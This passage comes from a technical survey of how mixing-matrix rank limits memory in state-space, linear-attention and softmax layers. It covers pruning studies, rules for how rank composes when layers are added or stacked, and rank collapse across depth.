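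An example for the second bound is a causal convolution with filter entries 1 and 0.5. On four tokens, its matrix is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its rank is 4 even though the filter has only two entries. But filter length does limit the order. With K + 1 entries, an input can affect only the current output and the next K, so the order is at most K. The four-token convolution in a Mamba block has order at most 3, and a recurrence can compute it by storing the last three inputs.

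The paper's bound for state-space layers is N⌈L/N⌉, where L is the number of tokens. This is always at least L, so the bound doesn't rule out any rank the layer's matrix could have. The benchmark scores don't depend on any of these bounds, but low ordinary rank cannot explain the scores.

### Approximating a softmax map with a recurrence

The same ranks explain why softmax attention needs a memory that grows with the text. Suppose the first three keys in a six-token text are 0, ln 2 and ln 3, and the last three queries are 0, 1 and 2. The past-to-future block that links the first three tokens to the last three then has rank 3, although each key is a single number. Linear attention with one-number keys has order 1 for any text. The order of a softmax head can reach half the length of the text if the keys and queries are all different.

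A softmax layer is a recurrence if its state is allowed to grow. Parnichkun and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the state stores every past input and row i of the attention map reads it out. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a transformer as a special case of a state-space model.

A fixed state can only approximate such a map, and *singular values* set a limit on how well. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of mutually orthogonal directions, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of a block, the best approximation of rank N leaves a squared error, summed over all entries, of

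σ²ₙ₊₁ + σ²ₙ₊₂ + …, with n = N

A recurrent layer with N state numbers has rank at most N in every block, so its error on a block cannot be lower than this value, whatever its transitions are.

The limit varies greatly with the attention pattern. These are idealised heads reading 1,024 tokens:

| What the softmax head does | Block at the middle cut | Order of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens so far | All rows are proportional | 1 |
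| Attends to the previous token | One nonzero entry | 1 |
| Copies the token 512 places back | 512 × 512 identity | 512 |

A recurrence can reproduce either of the first two patterns with one state number per value channel. The copying head's block has 512 equal singular values. A layer with 128-dimensional keys can reproduce at most 128 of them, so it misses at least 75% of the block's total squared weight.

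In Priming, Chattopadhyay and colleagues select the attention layers of a trained transformer that are easiest to replace. They initialise recurrent layers from those layers' weights, train each new layer to match the behaviour of the one it replaces, and then train the whole model on next-token prediction. On reasoning benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model with half its attention layers replaced scored within about 1% of the original transformer trained with the same recipe.

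This doesn't show that the replaced attention maps had low order. During the final training stage, the model can shift computation to the remaining attention layers or learn a different solution, so the scores measure how well the model adapts rather than how closely the matrices match. A direct test would compare each softmax map's singular values with the error of its replacement, measured before that stage.

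### The same layer can have a different order on another text

In a selective layer, the order is a property of the frozen matrix for one particular text, and it depends on what comes after the cut. Suppose a layer stores fifty unrelated facts and the rest of the text uses only one of them. If all later reads point in the same direction, the past-to-future block has rank 1, even though the layer had to store all fifty facts because the earlier text didn't determine which one would be needed.

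Parnichkun and colleagues therefore treat the order as a lower bound on the state size of a selective layer. A recurrence that reaches this bound may need coefficients that depend on future tokens. The rank of Wₖ alone depends only on tokens up to the cut, so it avoids this problem, but it also counts stored directions that don't affect any later output.

The position of the cut also limits the rank. Hₖ has k columns and T − k rows, so its rank is small near both ends of the text. At the last cut, Hₖ is a single row and has rank at most 1, however much information the layer stores. A plot of rank by position will therefore fall at the end even if the layer stores no less information there.

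Decomposing the full block can take a lot of computation, but the factorisation through the state lets the analyst decompose a smaller matrix instead. The analyst can apply a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into orthonormal columns and a small triangular factor, to both Rₖ and the transpose of Wₖ. Multiplying the first triangular factor by the transpose of the second gives an N × N matrix with the same nonzero singular values as Hₖ. With 128-number keys, this matrix is 128 × 128, however long the text is.

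### The rank of the state matrix

Two of the main studies of trained models measure the state matrix Sₖ instead of the past-to-future block. Both contain the factor Wₖ:

Hₖ = RₖWₖ, Sₖ = WₖVₖ

where Vₖ stacks the values of tokens 1 to k. Later queries and transitions can lower the rank of Hₖ, while the values can lower the rank of Sₖ. Either rank can therefore be high when the other is low. In the table, a plain linear-attention layer writes two values under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two later queries read them:

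| Values | Later queries | Rank of the state | Rank of the past-to-future block |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the layer keeps two tokens separate even though they carry the same value. In the second, it stores two different values, but later tokens read only one of them.

Nazari and Rusch (2026) show in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that the rank of the state cannot exceed the rank of the stacked keys or the rank of the stacked values. The bound by the keys holds for plain linear attention, DeltaNet and layers with one decay per head, but not for layers with a separate decay for each channel. For example, if two tokens write under the key (1, 1) and the second token halves only the second channel of the existing state, the first write ends up under (1, 0.5) while the second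 is under (1, 1). The state can then have rank 2 although the stacked keys have rank 1.

### Four ways to count directions

Exact rank is of little use for a trained model, because rounding errors and tiny writes make almost every singular value nonzero. Each study therefore uses some form of *effective rank*, but the definitions can give very different values. The last column shows the value each one gives for a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 0.01.

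| Study | Matrix measured | Effective rank | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnichkun and colleagues, tolerance version | Past-to-future block | Number of σₘ above a chosen τ, here 0.1 | 3 |
| Parnichkun and colleagues, entropy version | Past-to-future block | exp(−Σ pₘ ln pₘ), with pₘ = σₘ / Σσ | 1.77 |
| Sun and colleagues | State | Number of σₘ above 0.0001 × σ₁ | 4 |
| Nazari and Rusch | State | Σσₘ² / σ₁² | 1.02 |

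The Sun and colleagues row refers to *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its threshold is so low that a direction counts toward the rank even if it is thousands of times weaker than the strongest. Nazari and Rusch's measure, also known as the stable rank, stays close to 1 whenever one direction dominates. The same state could therefore be called "full rank" in one paper and "nearly rank 1" in another.

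The tolerance version also depends on the overall scale of the matrix, so scaling the keys up and the values down can raise it without changing the layer's output. This rescaling does not affect the other three measures.

### Effective state-size and recall

Parnichkun and colleagues call the effective rank of the past-to-future block the *effective state-size* and compare it with the nominal state size. They trained small models on recall, selective copying and compression tasks. In the recall task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for each key it sees again. The models used softmax attention, plain linear attention, or linear attention with either fixed or input-dependent decay. The researchers varied the nominal state size, the number of pairs and the length of the text.

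Across these models, effective state-size per stored pair correlated with recall accuracy much more strongly than nominal state size per pair. Within a single model, the correlation over training was strongest when the task was hard and the state was small. A model with a large state can learn an easy task without using much more of that state.

The models failed in two ways. Those with only eight numbers in their state used nearly all of them and lost accuracy as the number of pairs grew, a problem only a larger state can fix. In other cases, models with decay had enough nominal capacity for 128 pairs, but their effective state-size stayed low throughout training. Plain linear attention did not have this second problem.

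Decay is one possible explanation. If old writes shrink quickly, their columns in the past-to-future block become tiny and add little to its effective rank. Parnichkun and colleagues tested this by penalizing transitions far from the identity during training. The two decaying layers did worse than plain linear attention on recall without the penalty, but better with it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because weaker decay also makes each stored value easier to read.

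Initial decay rates can cause a similar problem. A Mamba layer without its short convolution failed the recall task almost completely with state sizes from 16 to 256, and before training its effective state-size barely grew with its nominal size. Mamba initializes A to −1, −2, −3 and so on. At a step size of 0.1, the first state entry has a half-life of about seven tokens and the 16th has a half-life of less than half a token, so further entries add almost no memory. In a hybrid of Mamba and gated linear attention, slowing this initial decay raised the effective state-size before training and the accuracy after training.

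Effective state-size also predicted how easily a layer could be made smaller. Parnichkun and colleagues distilled gated linear-attention layers with 256 state numbers into layers with fewer, using a method from *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick and colleagues, 2024) that trains the small layer to match first the large layer's mixing matrix and then its outputs. Layers with a higher effective state-size gave larger errors at every target size, as the limit from singular values would suggest. Because the original layers were already recurrent, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method approximates softmax maps.

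In language models, effective state-size changes with the text. In Falcon Mamba 7B and other open models, it dropped at tokens that separate passages, which is consistent with the layers discarding the previous passage. Parnichkun and colleagues then trained four one-billion-parameter models under identical conditions. The drops were clearest with softmax attention, weaker with input-dependent decay, barely visible with fixed decay and absent in plain linear attention. The models ranked in much the same order on predicting repeated word pairs, even though the first three had similar overall perplexity.

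The researchers conclude that adjusting memory to the text is a key mechanism for recall. Four models are too few to separate its effect from those of other differences between the layers. They also compared the drops at fixed tolerances, although softmax and linear-attention weights differ in scale, so part of the ranking may reflect that difference.

### High-rank and low-rank heads in Qwen3-Next

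Sun and colleagues measured the effective rank of the recurrent states in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model from Alibaba with 48 layers and states of 128 × 128 numbers per head. In about half the heads, the rank climbed close to the maximum of 128 as the model processed more text, while in the rest it stayed very low.

A head's group hardly changed with position or subject matter. In most layers, the ranking of heads at one position had a correlation above 0.90 with the ranking at a much later position, and the same heads had low rank on ordinary text, code and mathematical papers. The pattern changed only on artificial inputs of repeated characters or numbers, where the effective rank fell and oscillated with the repetition.

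Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the ranking must be stable, but it wrongly assumes that once the rank of a state stops growing, it can't start again. If a text repeats its first token and then introduces a new one, the rank can stay at 1 for the second token and rise to 2 at the third. The evidence that the ranking is stable therefore comes from the measurements.

To find out which heads matter, the researchers removed one group at a time and tested two versions of the model on mathematics problems and on finding a fact hidden in a long text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

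| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | None | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

Removing low-rank heads did far more damage than removing high-rank heads in both models, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. They suggest that high-rank heads store information indiscriminately and accumulate noise, while low-rank heads keep a few useful directions free of it. Based on this, they propose a pruning score that combines a head's effective rank with the size of its state, and report that it reduces memory use by 38.9% with little loss of accuracy.

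The Thinking model's 28-point drop in accuracy on the hidden-fact test after its high-rank heads were removed contradicts the claim that these heads are redundant. The tests also appear to be very small, since every score is a multiple of 1/32 up to rounding. If each test had 32 questions, the Instruct model's drop from 93.8 to 90.6 is one question. The large losses from removing low-rank heads are unlikely to be chance, but where removing high-rank heads caused a small loss, the true loss could be zero or several points. A comparison with removing randomly chosen heads would show how much of the difference comes from rank.

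The noise explanation is also untested. With a threshold of 0.0001, many faint directions are enough to make a state count as nearly full rank, and the measure doesn't show whether these directions hold noise or weakly stored facts.

### Removing half of the state

Nazari and Rusch reached a seemingly opposite result, that a few strong directions dominate trained states. They studied different models and also used a different formula for effective rank, which gives weak directions almost no weight. They divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank to get a *rank utilisation* between 0 and 1.

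They prove that low utilisation u can make reading from the state fragile. In the worst case, a small error in a query causes a relative error in the output at least 1/√u times as large as the relative error in the query. With u = 0.04, this factor is at least 5. The worst case occurs when the intended query points along the state's weakest direction and the error points along its strongest. Trained queries may rarely meet these conditions, so typical errors may be smaller.

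If much of the state contributes little, a smaller state might suffice. Nazari and Rusch removed channels from the keys and queries, which shrinks the state matrix itself. They had to choose among the existing channels because the short convolution filters each channel separately. Rotating the keys and queries together and keeping the strongest directions would have mixed the channels.

Their rank-based method picks channels whose recorded keys and queries are as independent of one another as possible. They compared it with choosing channels at random, by weight size, or by a gradient estimate of each channel's effect on the prediction loss. After pruning, they briefly fine-tuned each model to recover lost performance. The table shows results for the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet. Lower perplexity is better, and the last column averages accuracy over several standard tasks.

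| Channels removed | Chosen by | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.8 | 9.7 | 59.4 |
| 50% | Random | 16.9 | 11.5 | 57.8 |
| 50% | Gradient | 16.4 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| 50% | Rank | 16.3 | 12.0 | 58.0 |
| 75% | Random | 19.3 | 18.1 | 54.6 |
| 75% | Gradient | 17.8 | 12.5 | 56.8 |
| 75% | Rank | 17.9 | 14.7 | 56.2 |

Halving the state reduced performance only slightly on these tests. At that level, it hardly mattered which channels were removed, and the rank-based method did worse than random selection on LAMBADA. It clearly beat random selection only when three quarters of the channels were removed. Some pruned models beat the original on WikiText, probably because of the extra fine-tuning. The comparison includes no unpruned model with the same fine-tuning, so pruning may hurt performance more than the table suggests.

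Without fine-tuning, the method used to choose which parts of the state to remove matters more. In Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba-2 model, removing half the state raised WikiText perplexity from 14.5 to between 16.7 and 17.6 with the rank-based and gradient-based methods, and to 25.7 with a method based on weight size.

Average perplexity and short tasks may not reveal a loss of memory. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, the score of the halved and fine-tuned Gated DeltaNet fell from 81.3% to 61.9% at finding hidden facts, and from 38.8% to 27.5% on RULER, a broader set of long-text tests. The channels that seemed unnecessary for predicting ordinary text therefore helped with recall.

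The same reduction barely affected Qwen3.5 9B, which also has softmax-attention layers. Its score stayed at 100% on hidden facts and fell from 93.9% to 93.6% on RULER. Nazari and Rusch suggest that the attention layers preserve access to distant tokens when the recurrent state shrinks. But Qwen is also larger than the other model, was trained differently, and started at the maximum score on hidden facts, so testing that explanation would require otherwise identical models with and without attention layers.

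## What adding, multiplying and stacking layers does to rank

The order of a mixing matrix limits how much one recurrence can carry from past tokens to future outputs. A real model combines many such matrices by adding channels and heads together, putting a convolution in front of each recurrence, and stacking dozens of blocks. For each way of combining two matrices, a short proof gives the largest order the result can have.

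### The rules and their proofs

Let M₁ and M₂ be lower-triangular mixing matrices of order r₁ and r₂. A cut after token k splits each into four parts:

Mᵢ = rows (Pᵢ, 0) and (Hᵢ, Fᵢ)

Pᵢ maps past tokens to past outputs, and Fᵢ maps future tokens to future outputs. The block Hᵢ maps past tokens to future outputs, and its rank is at most rᵢ at every cut.

**Sums.** The block of M₁ + M₂ is H₁ + H₂. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the order of M₁ + M₂ is at most r₁ + r₂.

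**Products.** If M₁ acts first, the block of M₂M₁ is

H₂P₁ + F₂H₁

Information from a past token can stay in the past during the first layer and cross the cut in the second, or cross in the first layer and stay in the future during the second. These paths multiply H₂ and H₁, respectively, by another matrix, which cannot raise their rank, so the order is again at most r₁ + r₂.

**Elementwise products.** If H₁ is a sum of r₁ outer products apᵀ and H₂ is a sum of r₂ outer products bqᵀ, then H₁∘H₂ is the sum of the elementwise products of every pair of terms, one from each matrix. Each of these products is (a∘b)(p∘q)ᵀ, which is another outer product. There are r₁r₂ pairs, so the order of H₁∘H₂ is at most r₁r₂.

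If M₁ has no zeros on its diagonal, the corresponding block of its inverse is −F₁⁻¹H₁P₁⁻¹. Multiplying by invertible matrices leaves the rank unchanged, so the inverse also has order exactly r₁.

Adding a diagonal matrix, such as the identity, does not change any past-to-future block. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix rescales the rows or columns of each block. This preserves the block's rank if no scaling factor is zero; otherwise the rank may fall but cannot rise.

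| Operation | Order of the result | Published statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | At most r₁ + r₂ | Dao and Gu |
| Product | At most r₁ + r₂ | Dao and Gu |
| Elementwise product | At most r₁r₂ | None used; follows from the proof above |
| Inverse | r₁ | Dao and Gu give r₁ + 1 under their definition |
| Scaling by a diagonal matrix without zeros | r₁ | None used; follows from the proof above |
| Adding a diagonal matrix | r₁ | None used; follows from the proof above |

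Dao and Gu's rank bound for the inverse is one higher because their blocks include the diagonal. *Computing with Quasiseparable Matrices* (Pernet, 2016) leaves the diagonal out and gives each matrix two orders, one for the part below the diagonal and one for the part above. The proofs for sums and products don't require the entries above the diagonal to be zero, so both rules also hold for models that process a sequence in both directions, as many image models do.

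Multiplying two layers' matrices never gives a product with higher ordinary rank than either factor, but the product's order can be higher, because the two layers can carry different information across the same cut.

### A four-token example

Let L be the 4 × 4 matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, which computes a running sum and has order 1. Its square computes a running sum of running sums:

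| L² | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | | | |
| Output 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Output 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Output 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The lower-left block has rows (3, 2) and (4, 3) and determinant 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 1. Its rank is therefore 2, so L² has order 2 and reaches the product bound.

To compute L², the layer has to store two numbers, the running sum and the sum of those sums. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) both give a second output of 2. If two zeros follow, the next outputs are 3 and 4 in the first case, but 4 and 6 in the second, so the second output alone is not enough to compute the later ones.

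The elementwise product L∘L equals L, so its order is 1, which again matches the bound. The inverse of L has ones on the diagonal, −1 directly below it and zeros elsewhere. Its lower-left block has rows (0, −1) and (0, 0), so its order is 1. If blocks may include diagonal entries, the block in rows 2–3 and columns 1–2 has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Its rank is 2, which explains Dao and Gu's extra one.

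The product rule gives only an upper limit on order. Multiplying L by its inverse gives the identity, which has order 0, although the rule allows 2. The limit can also be too high when two factors share parts. DeltaNet's matrix is a masked query-key matrix times an inverse, and each factor has order up to 128 when keys have 128 numbers. The product rule gives a limit of 256, but the recurrence shows that the order is at most 128, because both factors use the same keys and can share one state.

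### Two stacked layers share one larger state

The product rule also has a direct interpretation as a recurrence. Suppose the first layer has state h and output yₜ, and passes that output to a second layer with state g:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ, yₜ = cₜᵀhₜ

gₜ = A′ₜgₜ₋₁ + b′ₜyₜ, zₜ = c′ₜᵀgₜ

Substituting the first line into the second gives a single layer whose state is h and g placed end to end. Its transition matrix and write vector are

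rows (Aₜ, 0) and (b′ₜcₜᵀAₜ, A′ₜ), and (bₜ, (cₜᵀbₜ)b′ₜ)

Dao and Gu make the same point without writing out the matrices. They observe that chaining two state-space models gives another state-space model, whose state size is the sum of the two models' state sizes.

The combined transition of two stacked layers is not diagonal even if each layer's own transition is, because the first layer's content feeds into the second layer's state. The combined matrix is block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are still those of the two layers' transitions, Aₜ and A′ₜ. With frozen coefficients, stacking layers that only decay therefore cannot create the negative or complex eigenvalues that state tracking needs. In the running model, the second layer computes its coefficients from the first layer's output, so a stack can do more than it could with frozen coefficients.

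Analysts can compute with the combined state instead of forming the full token-to-token matrix. According to *Time and space efficient generators for quasiseparable matrices* (2017), multiplying two n × n matrices of order s in this form takes on the order of s³n operations, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. With s = 128, this reduces the operation count by a factor of 8 at 4,096 tokens and 512 at 32,768 tokens, ignoring constants.

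### Which structures survive multiplication

Some mixing matrices have more structure than low order, and multiplication treats each kind differently.

| Structure | Product of two such matrices | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Diagonal | Gates, activation factors, normalisers |
| Lower-triangular Toeplitz | Lower-triangular Toeplitz | S4, short convolution |
| Nonzero only on the diagonal and K diagonals below it | The same form, with K₁ + K₂ diagonals | Short convolution |
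| Order r | Order at most r₁ + r₂ | Every recurrent layer |
| Non-negative rows that sum to one | Non-negative rows that sum to one | Softmax attention |
| Butterfly or Monarch | Usually neither | Fast structured layers |

A lower-triangular Toeplitz matrix applies a fixed filter, and applying two filters in turn is the same as applying one longer filter. A stack of S4 recurrences with only linear maps between them is therefore still a convolution. With a gate between them, the stack is no longer a convolution, because the gate scales each position differently. The product of two Toeplitz matrices also need not be Toeplitz if they have entries on both sides of the diagonal. For example, shifting a two-token sequence back one place and then forward again deletes one token and keeps the other, which no matrix with constant diagonals can do.

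Multiplying two Mamba-2 decay masks entry by entry gives another decay mask, whose decays are the products of the originals, so the order stays at 1. For the same reason, the mask that turns DeltaNet into Gated DeltaNet does not increase the order. In log-linear attention, the mask's order grows with the logarithm of the text length, so a layer whose keys have N numbers can have an order up to N times the mask's.

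A butterfly matrix is a product of sparse factors, each of which mixes pairs of positions a fixed distance apart, with distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Dao and Gu show that the decay mask is a special case. For the running sum L over four tokens, the factors are I + S and I + S², where S shifts the sequence by one token. Monarch matrices use two factors that mix larger groups of positions. For four tokens in groups of two, butterfly and Monarch matrices are the same family.

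Neither family is closed under multiplication, as the following example shows. In every 4 × 4 butterfly matrix whose distance-1 factor acts first, rows 1 and 3 are proportional within columns 1 and 2, because both rows use the same output of that factor. Swapping positions 1 and 2 is a butterfly operation, and so is swapping 1 and 2 and then swapping 1 and 3. Applying the second operation and then the first swaps only positions 2 and 3. Within columns 1 and 2, rows 1 and 3 of the resulting matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are not proportional. Two butterfly layers can therefore produce a matrix that no single butterfly layer can.

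### The order of one channel and of an averaged map

In a Mamba channel with a 16-dimensional state, the recurrence has order at most 16. The four-token convolution has order at most 3, so the product of the two has order at most 19. The frozen activation, gate and normaliser are diagonal matrices, and the direct input term adds another diagonal matrix, so none of them raises the limit. With 128-dimensional keys and the same convolution, the limit is 131.

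Maps for Mamba often average these matrices over channels. Each channel has its own decay rates, so the orders can add up. The rank can be largest at the middle cut, where it is at most T/2 for T tokens, so no matrix can have a higher order than that. For 2,048 tokens the limit is 1,024, which an average over 54 channels of order 19 can reach. In a Mamba-2 head, all value channels share the same recurrence matrix, so averaging it over them changes nothing. If the matrices include the gates and convolutions, which differ between channels, the order can grow again.

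Published maps often show absolute values, and taking absolute values can raise the order too. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1, −2), (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0) has rank 2. Without the minus signs, it has determinant 4 and rank 3. To measure memory, an analyst should therefore compute ranks from the signed matrix of a single channel or head.

### What happens across depth

The rollout method multiplies one matrix per layer, and each layer increases the product's order by at most that layer's own order. With a limit of 131 per layer, the bound reaches the ceiling for 2,048 tokens after eight layers. From then on, the bound allows any lower-triangular matrix. A map of the whole network can therefore show no low-rank structure even though every layer has it.

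Powers of the running-sum matrix can reach this bound. Each entry of the m-th power is a polynomial of degree m − 1 in the distance between tokens, so the power has order m if the text has at least 2m tokens. Trained layers might fall well below the bound, and only measuring the product itself could show how far.

The effective rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the effective ranks, which is not true of ordinary rank. Suppose one block has singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a second, rank-one block exactly cancels its strongest direction. Under the measure used by Nazari and Rusch, the two blocks have effective ranks of 1.04 and 1, but their sum has an effective rank of 4.

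A weaker rule holds for approximations. If H₁ is within ε₁ of a matrix of rank r₁, and H₂ is within ε₂ of one of rank r₂, then the block of M₂M₁ is within ‖F₂‖ε₁ + ‖P₁‖ε₂ of a matrix of rank r₁ + r₂. Distance here means the largest singular value of the difference between two matrices. Weak directions ignored in one layer can therefore matter if another layer amplifies them.

### Including channel mixing and frozen nonlinearities

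If we include the linear maps that mix channels, each token-to-token weight is a matrix over the channels of the residual stream. The proofs above still work if each block contains all channels of all the tokens on its side of the cut.

The calculation then has three parts, which follow from the same block proofs:

- **Within-token operations.** Linear maps, frozen gates, frozen normalisers and frozen channel mixers work on each token separately, so they cannot raise the rank of a past-to-future block. Biases stay outside the matrix.
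- **Recurrences.** Each one adds at most its total number of state values, counted over all channels, plus the inputs that its convolution stores.
- **Residual connections.** Each adds an identity, which leaves the order unchanged.

The frozen network therefore has order at most the sum of all its layers' state sizes. Multiplying out the residual connections gives a looser bound. For two layers, (I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁. Applying the sum rule to the expanded form bounds the order by 2(r₁ + r₂), whereas applying the product rule to the original form bounds it by r₁ + r₂.

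In a Mamba model whose blocks have twice as many channels as the residual stream, one block adds at most 38 numbers per residual channel. The ceiling for a text of T tokens is T/2 per residual channel, so a single block's limit is below the ceiling only for texts longer than 76 tokens. For 64 blocks, the limits sum to 2,432, which is below the ceiling only for texts longer than 4,864 tokens. These figures describe the frozen map for one text.

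The path decomposition offers a finer view. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, write the output of a stack of attention layers, apart from biases, as

Σ P_path X W_path

where X holds the token vectors. Each path picks one head per layer, or skips the layer. P_path multiplies the heads' token-to-token matrices, and W_path multiplies their channel maps. The same expansion works for frozen recurrent heads, because it only requires that one matrix acts across tokens and another across channels. Each P_path then has order at most the sum of the orders along its path.

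There are too many paths to list them all. In a model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or skip the layer, which gives 17²⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁹, paths. Layers with a separate gate or convolution for each channel also need a separate path for each channel.

### Token vectors can become alike with depth

Order describes how a layer moves information between tokens. Separate research studies over-smoothing, the tendency of the token vectors to become more alike with depth. Researchers also call this *rank collapse*, because in the limit all rows of X are identical or proportional, so X has rank 1.

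A matrix's order doesn't determine whether it makes the tokens' vectors nearly parallel. The running-sum matrix has order 1 but loses no information. With four tokens, applying it ten times is equivalent to using a single matrix of order 2, the largest possible, yet the first token supplies 77% of the weight in the last output. After 100 running sums the share is 97%, so the later tokens' vectors point in almost the same direction as the first's, unless the first vector is unusually small.

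A causal layer's mixing matrix is invertible if it has no zeros on the diagonal, in which case mixing alone never lowers the exact rank of X. Studies of collapse instead measure how far the token vectors are from a common vector.

### Rank collapse in attention

Dong and colleagues proved that attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks can make tokens more alike extremely fast. When tokens are similar, their queries and keys are similar too, so each token computes nearly the same average of the values. The next layer then starts from tokens that are even more alike.

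If ρ measures how far the tokens are from being identical, then after one layer it is at most cρ³, where c depends on the size of the weights. With c = 1, a distance of 0.5 falls to at most about 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. This rate is *doubly exponential* because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. The proof guarantees collapse only if the weights or the initial distance are small enough, but the researchers also saw it in tests outside those conditions.

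They ran three trained transformers, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the outputs of all three collapsed rapidly toward rank one. The researchers caution that removing these connections from a trained model also gives its feed-forward networks inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the test is weaker evidence of how much those networks help.

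With skip connections, some paths bypass most of the attention layers. Dong and colleagues showed that infinitely many choices of weights then avoid rank collapse at any depth. This proves only that such weights exist, and their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention does nothing. Their tests of trained paths are more informative. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 80% on memorising labels, 60% on sorting letters and 65% on finding convex hulls, while long paths did little better than guessing.

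Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalisation has no effect on collapse, but their formula rescales each feature across all tokens, whereas layer normalisation rescales each token separately. Later papers contradict this conclusion. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) cites a proof that normalisation permits equilibria of higher rank, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) lists both normalisation and residual connections among the things that slow collapse.

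They also expected low-rank and kernel-based attention to collapse faster because its attention matrix has low rank. That reasoning doesn't apply to causal linear attention, whose masked attention matrix usually has full rank.

### Rank collapse in state-space models

*Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to state-space models. It multiplies the skip connection by a strength λ, so a layer computes MX + λX and then rescales each token to length one. The usual skip connection has λ = 1, and λ = 0 removes it.

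For selective layers without a skip connection, they prove that the distance from the tokens' average after K layers is at most

√T (1 − c²ℓ²α²ᵀ)ᴷ

where α is a constant decay, c is a lower bound on the initial similarity of any two tokens, and ℓ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the key and query weights. The proof also assumes that every row of the mixing matrix sums to at least one.

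For layers that decay, this guarantee is weak on long texts because the text length is in the exponent. With c = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and α = 0.99, 64 layers reduce the bound to 29% of its initial value for 128 tokens. For 1,024 tokens, α²ᵀ is about one in a billion, so the bound barely shrinks. Collapse may still happen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

They show that collapse can be doubly exponential without normalisation too, because the mixing matrix depends on the square of the input. For a single token, a layer whose query, key and value all equal x outputs x³, so small inputs shrink very quickly. Their measure falls when all the vectors shrink towards zero, even if they still point in different directions.

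A two-token example from the paper shows how a skip connection changes the rate. Both tokens have length one, there is no decay, and queries, keys and values all equal the token vectors. The first token sees only itself, so its direction never changes. The second token moves towards the first, and each layer multiplies the tangent of the angle between them by (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). Starting from 60 degrees, the angle is:

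| Layers | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9° | 49.1° | 57.8° |
| 4 | 6.2° | 18.9° | 50.7° |
| 10 | 0.1° | 1.7° | 36.0° |

In this example, a positive skip connection slows collapse but never stops it. The factor's absolute value exceeds 1 only if λ is below −1.5, which matches the threshold Arangath Joseph and colleagues derive.

They also give a condition on λ that limits how fast any such model can collapse, provided the tokens start far enough apart. For Mamba, they suggest letting the squared distance shrink by a factor of 0.9999 per layer, which would preserve over 99% of it through 64 layers. Their formula would then require λ to be about 20,000 times the bound on the size of the mixing matrix, so the layer would hardly change its input. They acknowledge that the condition is too strict and that much smaller values of λ work in practice.

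### Gates, the first token and trained models

Arangath Joseph and colleagues then tested a pretrained Mamba-2 model with about two billion parameters and 64 layers. When they replaced its gates with a skip connection of adjustable strength λ, the token vectors collapsed at small λ, including the standard λ = 1, but not at larger positive or negative values. The model didn't collapse with its original gates and normalisation. Removing only the gates led to collapse in later layers, and removing the normalisation made the measure grow sharply.

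The results suggest that gates help keep tokens distinct, which makes sense because each gate depends on its own token. But removing gates from a trained model disrupts it in other ways, as removing skip connections did in the attention tests. The researchers also encoded their Wikipedia passages with BERT's tokenizer. Mamba-2 uses a different vocabulary, so the model probably read scrambled tokens.

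In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove a broader version of the two-token result. Their model treats depth as continuous time and includes a skip connection and normalisation, but no gate, convolution or channel mixer. Under their assumptions, every later token converges exponentially to the first token's direction or its exact opposite, for almost every starting point. The assumptions include a symmetric matrix linking reads and writes, and the same step size and decay rate in all channels.

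If the token vectors converge to two opposite directions, X still collapses to rank 1, but a measure of distance from the average token would not detect it. When half the vectors point one way and half the other, their average is zero and the distance is as large as it can be. The singular values of X would reveal the collapse whether the vectors converge to one direction or to two opposite ones.

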